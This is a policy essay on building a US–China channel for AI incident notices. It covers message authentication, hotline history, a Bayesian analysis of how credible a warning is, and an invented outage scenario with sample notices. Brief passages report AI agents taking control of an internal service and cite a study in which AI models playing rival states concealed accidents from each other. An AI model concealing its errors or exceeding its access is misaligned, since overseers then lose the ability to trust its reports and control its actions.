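Written messages are easier to protect. Each duty point would hold a secret key, a very long number that never leaves a sealed device. The device combines the key with the text of a notice to produce a code called a digital signature. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which the sender handed over in person beforehand. The check fails if anyone alters even one character on the way.

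A valid signature shows only that the sender's device signed the text. Someone who took over the terminal could sign a false notice. The intruder might even be the AI system that the notice should be about, since OpenAI's agents took control of an internal software service in 2026. The terminal should therefore stay off ordinary networks, and a person should press the button to send each message. Before a government acts drastically on a message, a second officer could use a separate line to confirm its reference number and ask a question from a sealed list that the two sides exchanged at their last meeting.

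### Translation and tests

In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided, the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and for the plane's unauthorised landing. Chinese state media used a phrase closer to a formal apology, while Washington insisted that it had not apologised. This ambiguity helped both governments end the dispute, but it would be dangerous in an incident notice, because an engineer in Beijing has to know whether the Americans have stopped an AI agent or are still trying to.

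The two governments can translate the boxes and standard entries in advance and give each a number. For plain text, they can sensibly follow the practice of the 1963 hotline, where each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates. The sender then never has to defend a clumsy translation of its own. A machine can produce a quick draft, but a translator who knows the subject should be on call to check it, especially for words such as "control" and "attack".

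Tests have to cover the people as well as the equipment. Operators on the Washington–Moscow link exchange test messages every hour, which shows that the machines work but not whether an American officer can find somebody at a cloud company on a Sunday night. To test that, the two duty points could take turns sending a monthly question that is harmless but requires a real enquiry, such as which office handles a given network address, and record how long the answer takes. Half of these tests should come without warning. Every test message would carry the word "exercise" in the first box so that nobody mistakes it for a real incident.

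### A line that survives the outage

An incident that calls for a warning may also disable the means of sending it. Duty officers who rely on office email need a working internet connection, a cloud provider and the service that checks their passwords, and an outage caused by AI agents could disrupt any of these.

An AI channel needs its own terminals, with a satellite link and a radio or cable route that use separate equipment, so that one failure does not disable both. The 1963 hotline had a back-up radio circuit for the same reason. Less expensive precautions also help, such as a generator, paper copies of the form and a printed list of telephone numbers. The two governments should agree in advance on the order in which to try the routes, or each may wait on a different one.

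The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a more ambitious design called CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Leaders of nuclear-armed states would exchange short encrypted texts on simple devices, and the messages could travel by many different radio and network paths if some failed. Open designs would let each government inspect the equipment for hidden access. CATALINK remains a proposal, and rivals would still have to agree on who builds and repairs the network.

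Christian Ruhl published a study of hotlines and global catastrophic risk for the charity adviser Founders Pledge in January 2023. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he discussed how governments could de-escalate after a nuclear war had knocked out their usual means of communication. An AI outage would normally be far milder, so a channel for it does not need equipment that survives nuclear explosions, but the equipment must work when the commercial internet is down.

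A network shared by many countries needs fewer connections than separate lines between each pair. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 separate lines (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* governments), but only nine connections to a shared network. For AI incidents, the greater benefit is that third countries could take part. If an incident involves a firm in Singapore running a Chinese model on an American machine, the United States and China may both need facts that only Singapore can get. On a shared network, one question could reach all three governments, and each would see that the others had received it.

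A government will admit less on a line shared with eight rivals than on a line with one. More members also mean more languages and more terminals that somebody could steal or break into. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents avoids some of these problems by letting a country notify others directly or through the IAEA, which passes the warning on. No agency has that role for AI. The United States and China would do better to start with two duty points and a format that other countries can adopt later, because a shared network would give Beijing and Washington another reason to postpone the first call.

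Wide membership also does not ensure that a government keeps communicating. According to War on the Rocks, Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

### Why Beijing has left calls unanswered

The United States and China already had a telephone link between their presidents when an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. American officials still struggled to reach anyone with authority, and about 12 hours passed before the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, met a senior Chinese diplomat. The two countries' defence ministries added a separate line in 2008.

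In August 2022 Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post. During the balloon crisis six months later, China refused a call from the American defence secretary. Its defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen the channel, but UA.News reports that contacts through it were limited.

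These failures had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials probably did not yet know what they were allowed to say. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act before then. In 2022 and 2023 the leadership had already decided on its response, and silence was part of its protest.

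Chinese strategists also object that crisis lines make risky behaviour safer. If a phone call can always clear up a collision, American forces have less reason to stay away from China's coast. The argument has some force for reconnaissance flights but very little for incidents at hospitals and banks, where no one is asserting a right to be present.

Different rules might help with the delay, though better equipment would not have solved either problem. The duty officer in Beijing needs a reply that the leadership has approved in advance and that can be sent within 15 minutes. It could consist of a reference number, the words "received, checking" and the time of the next message. This requires much less of the Chinese system than a conversation between ministers does. China accepted a similar arrangement in 1986 under the nuclear convention, which requires a continuously available contact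 point.

A prepared acknowledgement doesn't help if one side deliberately refuses to answer. The agreement could state that neither side will suspend the duty points over an unrelated dispute, but Beijing might still do so. An automatic line test would at least show Washington that the terminal was working and that the silence was deliberate.

### How much hotlines have helped

There is some evidence that hotlines prevent wars, but it is thin. Besides the mixed case of 1967, War on the Rocks cites the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when Washington used the link with Moscow to prevent miscalculation. But the United States also put its forces on a higher nuclear alert, so the link did not prevent a dangerous moment. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the vote. Much of the interference had already happened,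 and nobody can say with confidence what the warning prevented.

In all these cases, it is hard to tell how much the hotline helped. Leaders use a hotline when they already want to communicate, so a peaceful outcome may owe more to that wish than to the equipment. Researchers cannot know what would have happened in October 1973 without the line. The best argument for having a hotline is that it costs very little compared with the value of even a small chance of avoiding a war, provided that somebody answers it.

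Routine notices have a better record of surviving bad relations. When Russia suspended the last treaty limiting its long-range nuclear weapons in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Sending these notices requires no concession, and officers do it every year whether or not their presidents are speaking. An AI channel used every month for minor notices would have a similar advantage over one used only in a catastrophe.

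### The military memorandum

The two militaries promised in September 2026 to sign their crisis memorandum "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's wording. This was at least the third such promise in three years, after the reopening agreed in November 2023 and the two defence chiefs' agreement in Malaysia in October 2025 to establish military channels.

This time the delay seems to come mainly from Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a November South China Morning Post report, says that China proposed the memorandum and wants it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly. The Chinese defence ministry took ten days to confirm the meeting. The talks were still going on in mid-November.

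Experts cited by Kommersant consider the existing military mechanisms suitable only for tactical incidents, such as accidental collisions at sea or in the air, and too limited for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. A narrow memorandum would add a few rules for ships and aircraft, while a broad one could cover an AI error that sets forces in motion, such as the false report about the Chinese cargo ship. It might also give Chinese officers advance permission to acknowledge a call, which would address the delay that Freeman describes.

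Neither version would cover banks and hospitals, so the AI incident channel would still need its own duty points. An officer at one desk may also receive a message meant for the other, so both sets of rules should require the receiving office to forward it within minutes and tell the sender who now has it.

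## When a warning is believed and when a government stays silent

An attacker can claim "this was an accident" as easily as an honest government can. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence. An aggressor who expects to escape detection has little to lose by lying. The officer who receives a notice therefore has to decide how much weight to give it, and can do so using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

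### The arithmetic of a warning

Suppose payments are failing in one country and much of the traffic comes from a rival. Before hearing from the rival, officials put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent. Suppose also that governments give notice in 80 per cent of accidents, and that attackers send a false notice in 40 per cent of attacks. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

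It helps to picture 1,000 failures of this kind, of which 300 are attacks and 700 are accidents.

- The 700 accidents produce 560 honest notices and 140 silences.
- The 300 attacks produce 120 false notices and 180 silences.

If a notice arrives, officials are facing one of 680 cases, and 120 of those are attacks. The chance of an attack has fallen from 30 to about 18 per cent. If nothing arrives, they are facing one of 320 cases, of which 180 are attacks, so the chance has risen to about 56 per cent. Bayes' rule puts the calculation for a notice in one line, where the vertical bar means "given":

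P(attack | notice) = (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

If the notice contains something the receiver can check, and only 5 per cent of attackers would risk faking it, attackers send 15 false notices instead of 120. The chance of an attack is then about 3 per cent after a notice and about 67 per cent after silence. The table compares these results with a period before any agreement, when governments rarely tell each other anything.

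| | Accidents with a notice | Attacks with a false notice | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Agreement, notice cannot be checked | 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Agreement, notice can be checked | 80% | 5% | 3% | 67% |

A notice's credibility depends more on whether its content can be checked than on how quickly it arrives. It has to arrive before the cabinet decides what to do, but an early notice is not especially trustworthy. An attacker knows when the attack will start and can prepare a false notice, while an honest government may still be looking for the cause of an accident. If 40 per cent of attackers sent a false notice, an unchecked notice would lower the chance that an incident was an attack only to 15 per cent, even if honest governments gave notice of every accident.

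An agreement also makes an unreported accident look more like an attack. Without an agreement, silence is normal and barely changes the other government's estimate of whether it was attacked. Once both governments have promised to report accidents, silence leads the other government to judge an attack more likely than not. This is a good reason to report, but it also casts suspicion on a government that is silent because it doesn't yet know what is happening. Such a government should at least send the prepared "checking" reply.

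The result also depends on how suspicious the receiver already was. If officials' suspicion starts at 80 per cent, an unchecked notice lowers it to 67 per cent, and they will probably keep preparing for an attack. A checkable notice lowers it to 20 per cent. This fits the role-play in Thailand, where participants decided that "Green-Land" could not persuade "Blue-Land" to drop its suspicions after a fatal malfunction.

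The example treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed, but attackers would learn. If silence looks incriminating and sending a false notice has no downside, more of them will send one. If all of them did, an unchecked notice would slightly raise the recipient's estimate of the chance of an attack, from 30 to 35 per cent, and honest governments would gain nothing by sending one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of how rivals make themselves believed, starts from the problem that people cannot credibly convey what only they know when others can see that they have a reason to lie.

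### What makes a notice costly to fake

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary loss if it breaks its word. It distinguishes four kinds and applies them to AI policy in general. The last column of the table extends them to incident notices.

| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | Possible use for incident notices |
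|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses face if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | A published deadline for reporting |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Large testing facilities | A duty office with trained staff |
| Instalment costs | Keeps paying later | Continued verification of AI systems | Regular drills and answers to questions |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but may recover the money | More interpretable models | Clear logs, which also help developers find faults |

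These investments suggest that a government takes notification seriously, but it can still lie through a duty office it has paid for. During an incident, the receiver needs to see the sender do something that would be much more damaging to a liar than to an honest government.

A government comes closest to proving that its warning is honest when it has the agents stopped where the other side can see it. If agents are overloading a Chinese bank's systems, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that a developer will cut off a particular group of them at 14:10, and the bank's engineers could watch whether the load falls at that minute. An honest government wants to stop the agents anyway, while an attacker would have to interrupt its attack to do the same. This works less well for theft, because a thief who has already copied the files loses nothing by stopping.

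An attacker gives up more by sharing identifiers and logs, because it loses the use of any server or method that the victim learns to recognise. The victim can also compare the logs with its own records, which a liar may not have seen. OpenAI and Hugging Face established whose agents were responsible by comparing credentials and addresses. A well-prepared state could plant a false trail in advance, but it would have to guess what the victim had recorded.

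An honest sender can also invite questions. With each answer, a lying sender risks contradicting the victim's records, especially if the receiver includes a few questions to which it already knows the answers. A refusal to answer is only weak evidence of lying, since an honest government will also decline to explain how its intelligence agencies monitor a network.

Finally, a government that has sent 20 truthful notices about minor incidents would damage its reputation by sending a false one, so its record is some evidence that a new warning is true. The receiver should still be careful with this evidence when the stakes are high, because an attacker could send truthful notices for years so that one important lie is believed.

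A notice can also look more reliable than it is. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the analyst in the cargo ship case used AI twice, once to interpret the intelligence and once to put the findings into a standard format. A notice on an agreed form could be accepted as uncritically as that report was, so the duty officer should know which entries the engineers have checked.

Research on verifying AI agreements mostly deals with a larger task than checking a single warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, and argues that even after a serious scare, states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China could verify compliance when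 either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Its standard is that verification should make it "difficult to lie without getting caught".

An incident notice can meet that standard with much less equipment, because the receiver has to check only a few claims about one event. But verification is much better at exposing false notices than missing ones. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese network unnoticed and Washington doesn't report it, Beijing has no claims to check against its own logs.

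### Reasons to stay silent

A government with nothing to hide about its intentions may still prefer silence, because a useful notice exposes weaknesses. The former American officials in Chow's report support AI talks partly to gain this kind of insight into China. CSET acknowledges the tension between transparency and security, and advises governments to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal something.

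Companies have their own reasons to stay silent. A notice may later become evidence in a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI. Bad news can also lower a listed company's share price. Its lawyers may object to telling two governments before telling investors, because anyone who reads the notice early could trade on it. An agreement could reduce this problem by leaving company names out of the first notice, although a well-informed reader might guess them.

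Officials also fear blame at home. If they report a failure, opponents can use the document against them, and they may never have to explain a failure they keep quiet about. The error in the cargo ship case became public only months later, through CNN's sources. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes one of them saying the false report had "almost started a war". An official would have had to feel unusually secure to volunteer that to Beijing.

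A notice from China could also become an argument for American export controls. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped, members of Congress could cite the report as a reason to deny China the chips to train the next one. China has reason to fear this after the chip curbs of November, which analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to test the détente between the two countries. Washington could promise not to use notices in this way, but Beijing would be unwise to rely on that promise, because American officials would still know what the notices said.

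*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on concealment, though its players were AI models. Models including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and in 18 of 21 games, simulated accidents made a player's move more escalatory than intended. The models did not disclose the accidents, even though the prompts raised the possibility of doing so, and rivals tended to attribute the escalation to the other side's character or intentions. The study does not establish whether the models preferred ambiguity or communicated poorly. The results are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but researchers have documented that people in real crises also blame character for accidents.

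The arithmetic above gives governments a reason to resist these temptations, because a rival that hears nothing may be more likely to assume an attack. But this applies only if the rival has noticed something. During a payment failure, the victim is already looking for a culprit. In a case like the Medicare breach, which Australia might never have discovered without OpenAI's email, a government that stays silent faces no consequences unless the truth comes out later. It will therefore be easier for an agreement to encourage notices about outages than about quiet intrusions.

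### Whether the channel is only symbolic

Several critics think the September summit produced little of substance on AI. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) calls it a possible "fatal blunder" in which the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Trump had given some reason to expect little when he wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

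In *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Sam Bresnick of CSET predicts that the notification mechanism is unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. The unanswered calls of the past are consistent with his prediction. In the Bayesian example, silence is alarming because governments usually report their accidents. But if Beijing signs an agreement and its officials still rarely report anything, Chinese silence should mean almost as little as it did before, and American officials who assumed otherwise could mistake a slow bureaucracy for an attack.

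Chris McGuire led American AI policy towards China on the National Security Council under President Biden. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, he said the limited September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

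If McGuire is right, the choice was probably between a thin agreement and none. The channel still needs operating rules to be useful, but most of the missing rules are modest and do not require the two governments to be friendly. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents would also show American officials how Beijing behaves when it has an accident, which they need to know to interpret its silence.

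### Whether it helps the side that is behind

The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that he would rather not integrate American and Chinese efforts on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

McGuire gave the fullest version of this concern in May, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argued that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to close an eight-month gap, that it has a poor record on arms control commitments, and that any agreement to limit its AI development would be impossible to verify. He recommended much tighter export controls and a dialogue confined to safety. He thought a wider American lead would eventually give China a reason to accept limits and comply with them.

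Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in the 2024 Geneva talks, similarly said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage. He worried that Beijing might see American calls for a slowdown as a chance to sell its own models around the world. But he noticed that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and that China's leaders spoke about them somewhat more openly.

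These arguments are much stronger against an agreement to limit AI development than against an incident channel. A notice that an agent is overloading a bank doesn't transfer any chips or model weights. The riskiest part is the description of how the agent got in, and the sender can limit that to what the victim needs to defend itself. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a similar separation for the wider dialogue, in which technical experts would share methods of testing and reducing risks without bargaining or discussing export controls. They might also agree to contact each other when something urgent happened.

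Sending a notice also benefits the sender, even if the rival never sends one back. If American AI agents are accidentally disrupting Chinese hospitals, Washington wants Beijing to know that it is an accident. This partly answers a worry that CNAS (2026) attributes to sceptics, that agreements constrain the United States more than China. CNAS accepts that China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal calls for vigilance, but argues that diplomacy gives Washington a way to convey firm messages. Sending notices that reveal a great deal would still be a bad bargain if the other side sent none, so the two governments should start with notices that reveal little.

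Bresnick writes that Beijing has the opposite suspicion, that American talk of safety is meant to lock China in second place. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected more American controls to follow. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

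Both sides can avoid confirming this suspicion by keeping requests to stop certain agents separate from demands to stop developing a model. Beijing could reasonably agree within an hour to stop the agents. If American officials used every Chinese notice to demand a pause in development, Beijing would have good reason to stop sending them.

### Whether it excuses recklessness

A channel might also make governments and companies less careful. A developer could run a dangerous test, let its agents damage a foreign network and expect an official apology to settle the matter. An intelligence service could even spy on purpose, then report it as an accident if the victim noticed.

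The incentive for companies is probably small. A developer whose agents break into a hospital still faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps the loss of its licence to operate, and a message between governments need not change that. Spies who used the excuse would give away their method if a notice had to include enough detail for the victim to recognise and block it. They could also use the excuse only a few times before the pattern became obvious.

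The objection is harder to dismiss for armed forces. Fear of an unintended war is one of the main reasons to test autonomous weapons cautiously, and a channel that reduces this fear may encourage commanders to deploy them sooner. Two governments can limit the effect by reviewing accidents together and asking what each has changed since the last accident. If a military reports the same failure three times, its rival is entitled to ask why the system is still in service, even if every report was true.

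## A worked example: an outage caused by interacting AI agents

Nobody has yet traced a national outage to interacting AI agents. The case below is invented, but its scale and recovery time come from two real failures of ordinary software.

### Two real outages as a yardstick

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 universal time, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair every one by hand, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes and emergency call centres were out for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*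 (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its sensors, the programs that report from customers' computers, were back online late on 24 July, five days after the crash. The outage cost an estimated $5.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

The other failure hit Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026. Microsoft's automatic systems had moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto servers that also handle its email. Some of those servers were out of use when traffic reached its usual peak during the American working day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal limits, but the combination exposed a hidden software defect. Servers stopped responding, the system moved their traffic to the remaining ones, and those failed too.

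More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The disruption lasted from 16:20 universal time on 12 November until 16:10 the next day.

Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and any role for AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. But the outage shows how a sensible automatic response can spread a failure. Amazon's cloud service had a comparable problem in October 2025. InfoQ (2025) attributes it to a race condition in an automated system, a fault that appears only when processes finish in a certain order. The disruption lasted more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

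A shared login service is more like these cloud services than like 8.5 million separate computers, because its own engineers can repair it centrally. The hypothetical outage therefore lasts 20 hours.

### How the invented outage begins

Two rival countries, Astria and Belmar, claim the same islands. Astria's navy will begin an exercise near them tomorrow, and Belmar has recalled its ambassador.

Manufacturers and retailers in both countries use purchasing agents to order and pay for goods. Ports and shipping lines use operations agents, which release a container once they detect the payment. All these agents, and the banks' payment systems, log in through one company in a third country. The United States and China probably share fewer services than Astria and Belmar do, so a real outage affecting both would more likely start at a firm that does business in both, such as a shipping line.

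The login service can handle 800,000 logins a minute and receives 600,000 a minute on a normal morning. At 06:00 universal time, routine maintenance interrupts it for one minute, and 600,000 logins fail. Every agent whose login fails tries again a minute later. In half the cases, the agent at the other end of the deal also notices that something is missing and logs in to check. Each failed login therefore leads to an average of 1.5 new attempts.

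- In the second minute, the service is working again and receives the usual 600,000 logins plus 900,000 new ones. It handles 800,000, and 700,000 fail.
- In the third minute 850,000 fail, and in the fourth 1,075,000.

If agents only repeated their own logins, without the checks, the number of failures would drop from 600,000 to 400,000, then to 200,000, then to zero. A company that tests only its own agents would see this harmless decline, because the growth comes from the checks between companies.

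The usual limits on retries reduce the danger but don't remove it. Cloudflare's *Retries*, for example, describes a default limit of three retries for agents, with random variation in the waits so that the agents don't all return at once. But the limit applies to each operation separately, so a check by another company's agent gets up to three retries of its own.

The table follows the outage from the first interruption.

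| Hour | What happens | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The login service stops for a minute, and a backlog builds up | Its engineers see a busy morning |
| 1 | Card payments fail in both countries, and ports cannot release containers | Each bank and port sees its own failed logins |
| 2 | Six Astrian ports and five in Belmar have stopped. Astrian banks block automated logins from abroad | Both governments have reports from several victims |
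| 3 | The login service restarts and fails again within minutes | Its engineers suspect an attack |
| 4 | A second restart fails | Newspapers in Belmar report that Astria has cut off Belmar's traffic |
| 5 | Payments and ports are still down | Belmar's leaders meet to decide whether to cut network links and put cyber forces on alert |
| 9 | The login service sorts its traffic by the software that sent it | Engineers recognise purchasing and port agents |
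| 10–18 | Companies pause their agents, some with great difficulty | Both governments can follow the falling load |
| 20 | The login service is stable | Ports start on the waiting containers |

Each operator sees only its own part of the failure. A bank knows that logins are failing but not why the attempts keep repeating. The login service's operator can see the surge of requests but not which purchasing agent and which port agent are in conflict over the same container. Real outages already cause this confusion on a smaller scale. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that a stalled AI task may look to users like a simple platform failure even when the fault lies in the cloud, the login service or the network routing.

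Belmar's leaders know that their ports stopped operating just before a rival's naval exercise and that the rival's banks then blocked Belmar's traffic, so they could reasonably guess that this was an attack.

### Seven and a half hours, or three

An ordinary notice from Astria would arrive too late for the leaders' meeting. The times below are assumptions.

| Step | Ordinary notice | First notice authorised in advance |
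|---|---|---|
| Detect a serious failure | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Companies sort out what happened | 3 hours | Continues after the notice |
| Government decides or approves | 2 hours | Half an hour |
| Send the message | Half an hour | Half an hour |
| Notice goes out | Hour 7.5 | Hour 3 |

The three hours assumed for the companies are probably optimistic. Microsoft needed three hours to establish that its problem was unavailable servers rather than a surge of traffic, according to El Cronista's timeline, and it owned all the servers. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats because their diagnostic data was spread across separate systems. One executive compared the experience to a "fog of war". In the invented case, the data is spread across dozens of companies,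 some of them competitors.

If the companies needed ten hours, the ordinary notice would go out at hour 14.5, but the first notice would still go out at hour 3. The first notice goes out before the meeting as long as the government detects the failure within four hours. The half-hour for approval gives Astria's duty officer time to apply the four-question test and have a colleague check the entries. In this case, the answer to all four questions is yes.

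After the message is sent, Belmar's duty officer must still get it into the leaders' briefing, and there are two hours to do so. If Belmar's rules require a minister to approve every document for that meeting, the notice could still be awaiting approval while the leaders discuss newspaper reports.

### The three messages Astria sends

The wording below is invented and uses the agreed form. At 09:00, three hours after the first failure, Astria sends this:

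> This is Notice 1 about a real event, not an exercise. A failure that began at about 06:00 is affecting card payments and container releases at six ports. We do not know the cause. AI agents may be involved, and we have seen no sign of intrusion so far. We are not attributing this failure to anyone. At 07:50 some of our banks blocked automated logins from all foreign addresses, including yours. Do you see similar failures? We will send our next message at 10:30, even if we have nothing new.

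Belmar receives the sentence about the banks an hour before its newspapers report the block. The notice gives no assurance about Astria's cyber forces. That assurance would have to come from somebody with authority over them.

The update goes out half an hour before the leaders meet:

> Update 1 to notice 1, 10:30.
>
> Changed: eight ports are affected, not six.
>
> Added: a login service in a third country stopped answering at 06:00. It has been restarted twice and failed again each time. Automated software is probably repeating logins. The logins come from addresses in at least nine countries, including yours and ours.
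>
> Unchanged: the cause is still unknown.
>
> Planned: from 12:00 we may ask companies here to pause purchasing agents that use this service.
>
> Please ask your ports and companies whether their agents use it.
>
> The next message will be at 12:30.

Belmar can check much of this itself by asking the login company about the restarts and looking for repeated requests from its own ports. This doesn't rule out an attack, as the earlier probability calculation showed, but the leaders now have a reason to wait two hours for the next message before they cut any links.

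Astria sends the closing message the next morning, six hours after the service became stable:

> This 08:00 message closes notice 1. The login service has worked normally since 02:00, and our banks lifted their block on foreign addresses at 05:00. Agents from many companies probably caused the outage by repeatedly trying to log in after a one-minute interruption. We have found no sign of intrusion and are still looking. Some agents are still paused. Companies will restart them in groups from 12:00, after checking for duplicate orders. We will send our findings within ten days and reopen this notice if they change anything above.

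This message ends the emergency, but the investigation continues. Microsoft published its final report eight days after its outage began, so promising one within ten days is realistic for a simple case but perhaps rash when the failure involves systems with many owners.

The sentence about duplicate orders could also keep Belmar's officials from mistaking a new rush of orders for a second attack. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again* describes a hypothetical hospital agent that orders supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent may order everything again once it is back online. In the invented case, thousands of these repeat orders could reach the ports on the same morning, and officials who had read only that the service was working normally might not know why.

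### If most of the agents run in one country

Suppose at hour 9 the login service finds that agents run from Astria sent seven in ten of the repeated logins. Astria's government must now tell Belmar. The companies supply the facts, but a purchasing software firm's message would not reach Belmar's leaders, and the firm could not speak for Astria.

Astria may state the share and the records behind it, and that it has found no instruction to cause a failure. It should not yet call the outage an accident, because investigators still have to check whether anyone tampered with the agents. It should also avoid saying that its agents *caused* the outage, because the backlog would have cleared in a few minutes without the checks between companies, many of which came from port agents in Belmar. Such a statement would be hard to take back, since Astria would seem to be shifting the blame if it later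 said that Belmar's agents also played a part.

The message should also give the time at which the operators will pause these agents, so Belmar can watch the load. If the load doesn't fall at that time, Astria has to explain why before Belmar asks.

Most corrections will be to numbers. For example, the share might fall from 70 to 55 per cent when Belmar's ports hand over their logs. Astria would then send the new figure, the old one and the reason for the change. Belmar already has a copy of the old figure, so deleting it would not hide the change.

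If the agents run mainly in Belmar, the duty to explain passes to Belmar. Astria can help by sending the evidence with a question. The statement "your agents are attacking our ports" would correctly identify where the agents run, but it would also allege an intent that Astria has no evidence for.

### If nobody owns the failure

Now suppose the repeated logins came from agents run by 140 companies in nine countries, and no company accounted for more than 3 per cent of them. As in the payment failure, no company would recognise that it had an incident of its own to report.

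The most practical rule is that whichever government first sees serious effects sends the first notice, regardless of who owns the agents. This rule requires Astria to accept responsibility only for the accuracy of its message. If both governments send a notice at about the same time, the duty points link the two under one case number. An agreement could instead assign the first notice to the country with the largest share of the traffic, but nobody knows the shares until hour 9. It could also assign it to the country that hosts the failing service, but in this case that country has no channel to either rival.

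After that, the two governments can send a joint message. Leaders, banks and newspapers in both countries would then be working from the same facts:

> Astria and Belmar are dealing with the same failure. Automated agents from many companies are overloading a login service that both countries use. Neither government has found evidence that the other caused this. Both are asking companies to pause the agents involved.

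The third sentence is deliberately weaker than "neither government caused this", which neither can prove. A government that had carried out an attack would sign it too, so the message is more useful against rumours than as evidence. During the American outages of November 2026, the political activist Laura Loomer claimed without evidence that they were a coordinated cyberattack, according to The Korea Times' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any hostile role on 17 November, five days after the first outage and two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A denial by one government could not stop the rumours. A joint denial probably wouldn't either, but it would make it harder for officials in both capitals to encourage them.

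Drafting a joint text could take all day. The duty points should therefore have a few sentences approved in advance, and either side should be able to strike out any it cannot support. If they agree on nothing within an hour, each government sends its own message.

A joint message also needs a rule for corrections. Neither government should be able to change the text alone, but either must be free to withdraw its support for a sentence. Otherwise, a government that learned a sentence was false would have to stand by it or break the agreement. A government withdrawing its support would tell the other first and allow an hour for a reply before telling the public.

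### If the first notice is wrong

In the third version, there is a real intrusion. At 13:40, an Astrian port discovers that a person or program used a stolen password and a server in Belmar to copy its cargo records at 08:20. Astria's first notice, sent 40 minutes after the theft, reported no sign of intrusion so far. This was true when the duty officer sent it, but it gave Belmar's leaders reason to think there had been no intrusion.

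Astria sent the notice, so Astria must correct it, even though Belmar is now a suspect. It should do so before it briefs the press or changes any alert level:

> **Correction to notice 1, 14:15.** We withdraw the statement "No sign of intrusion so far." At 13:40 one of our ports found that someone had copied cargo records at 08:20 with a stolen password. The connection came from a server in your country. We do not know who used the server, or whether the copying is related to the outage. The rest of notice 1 stands. Who rents the server at the address below? Please reply by 16:15.

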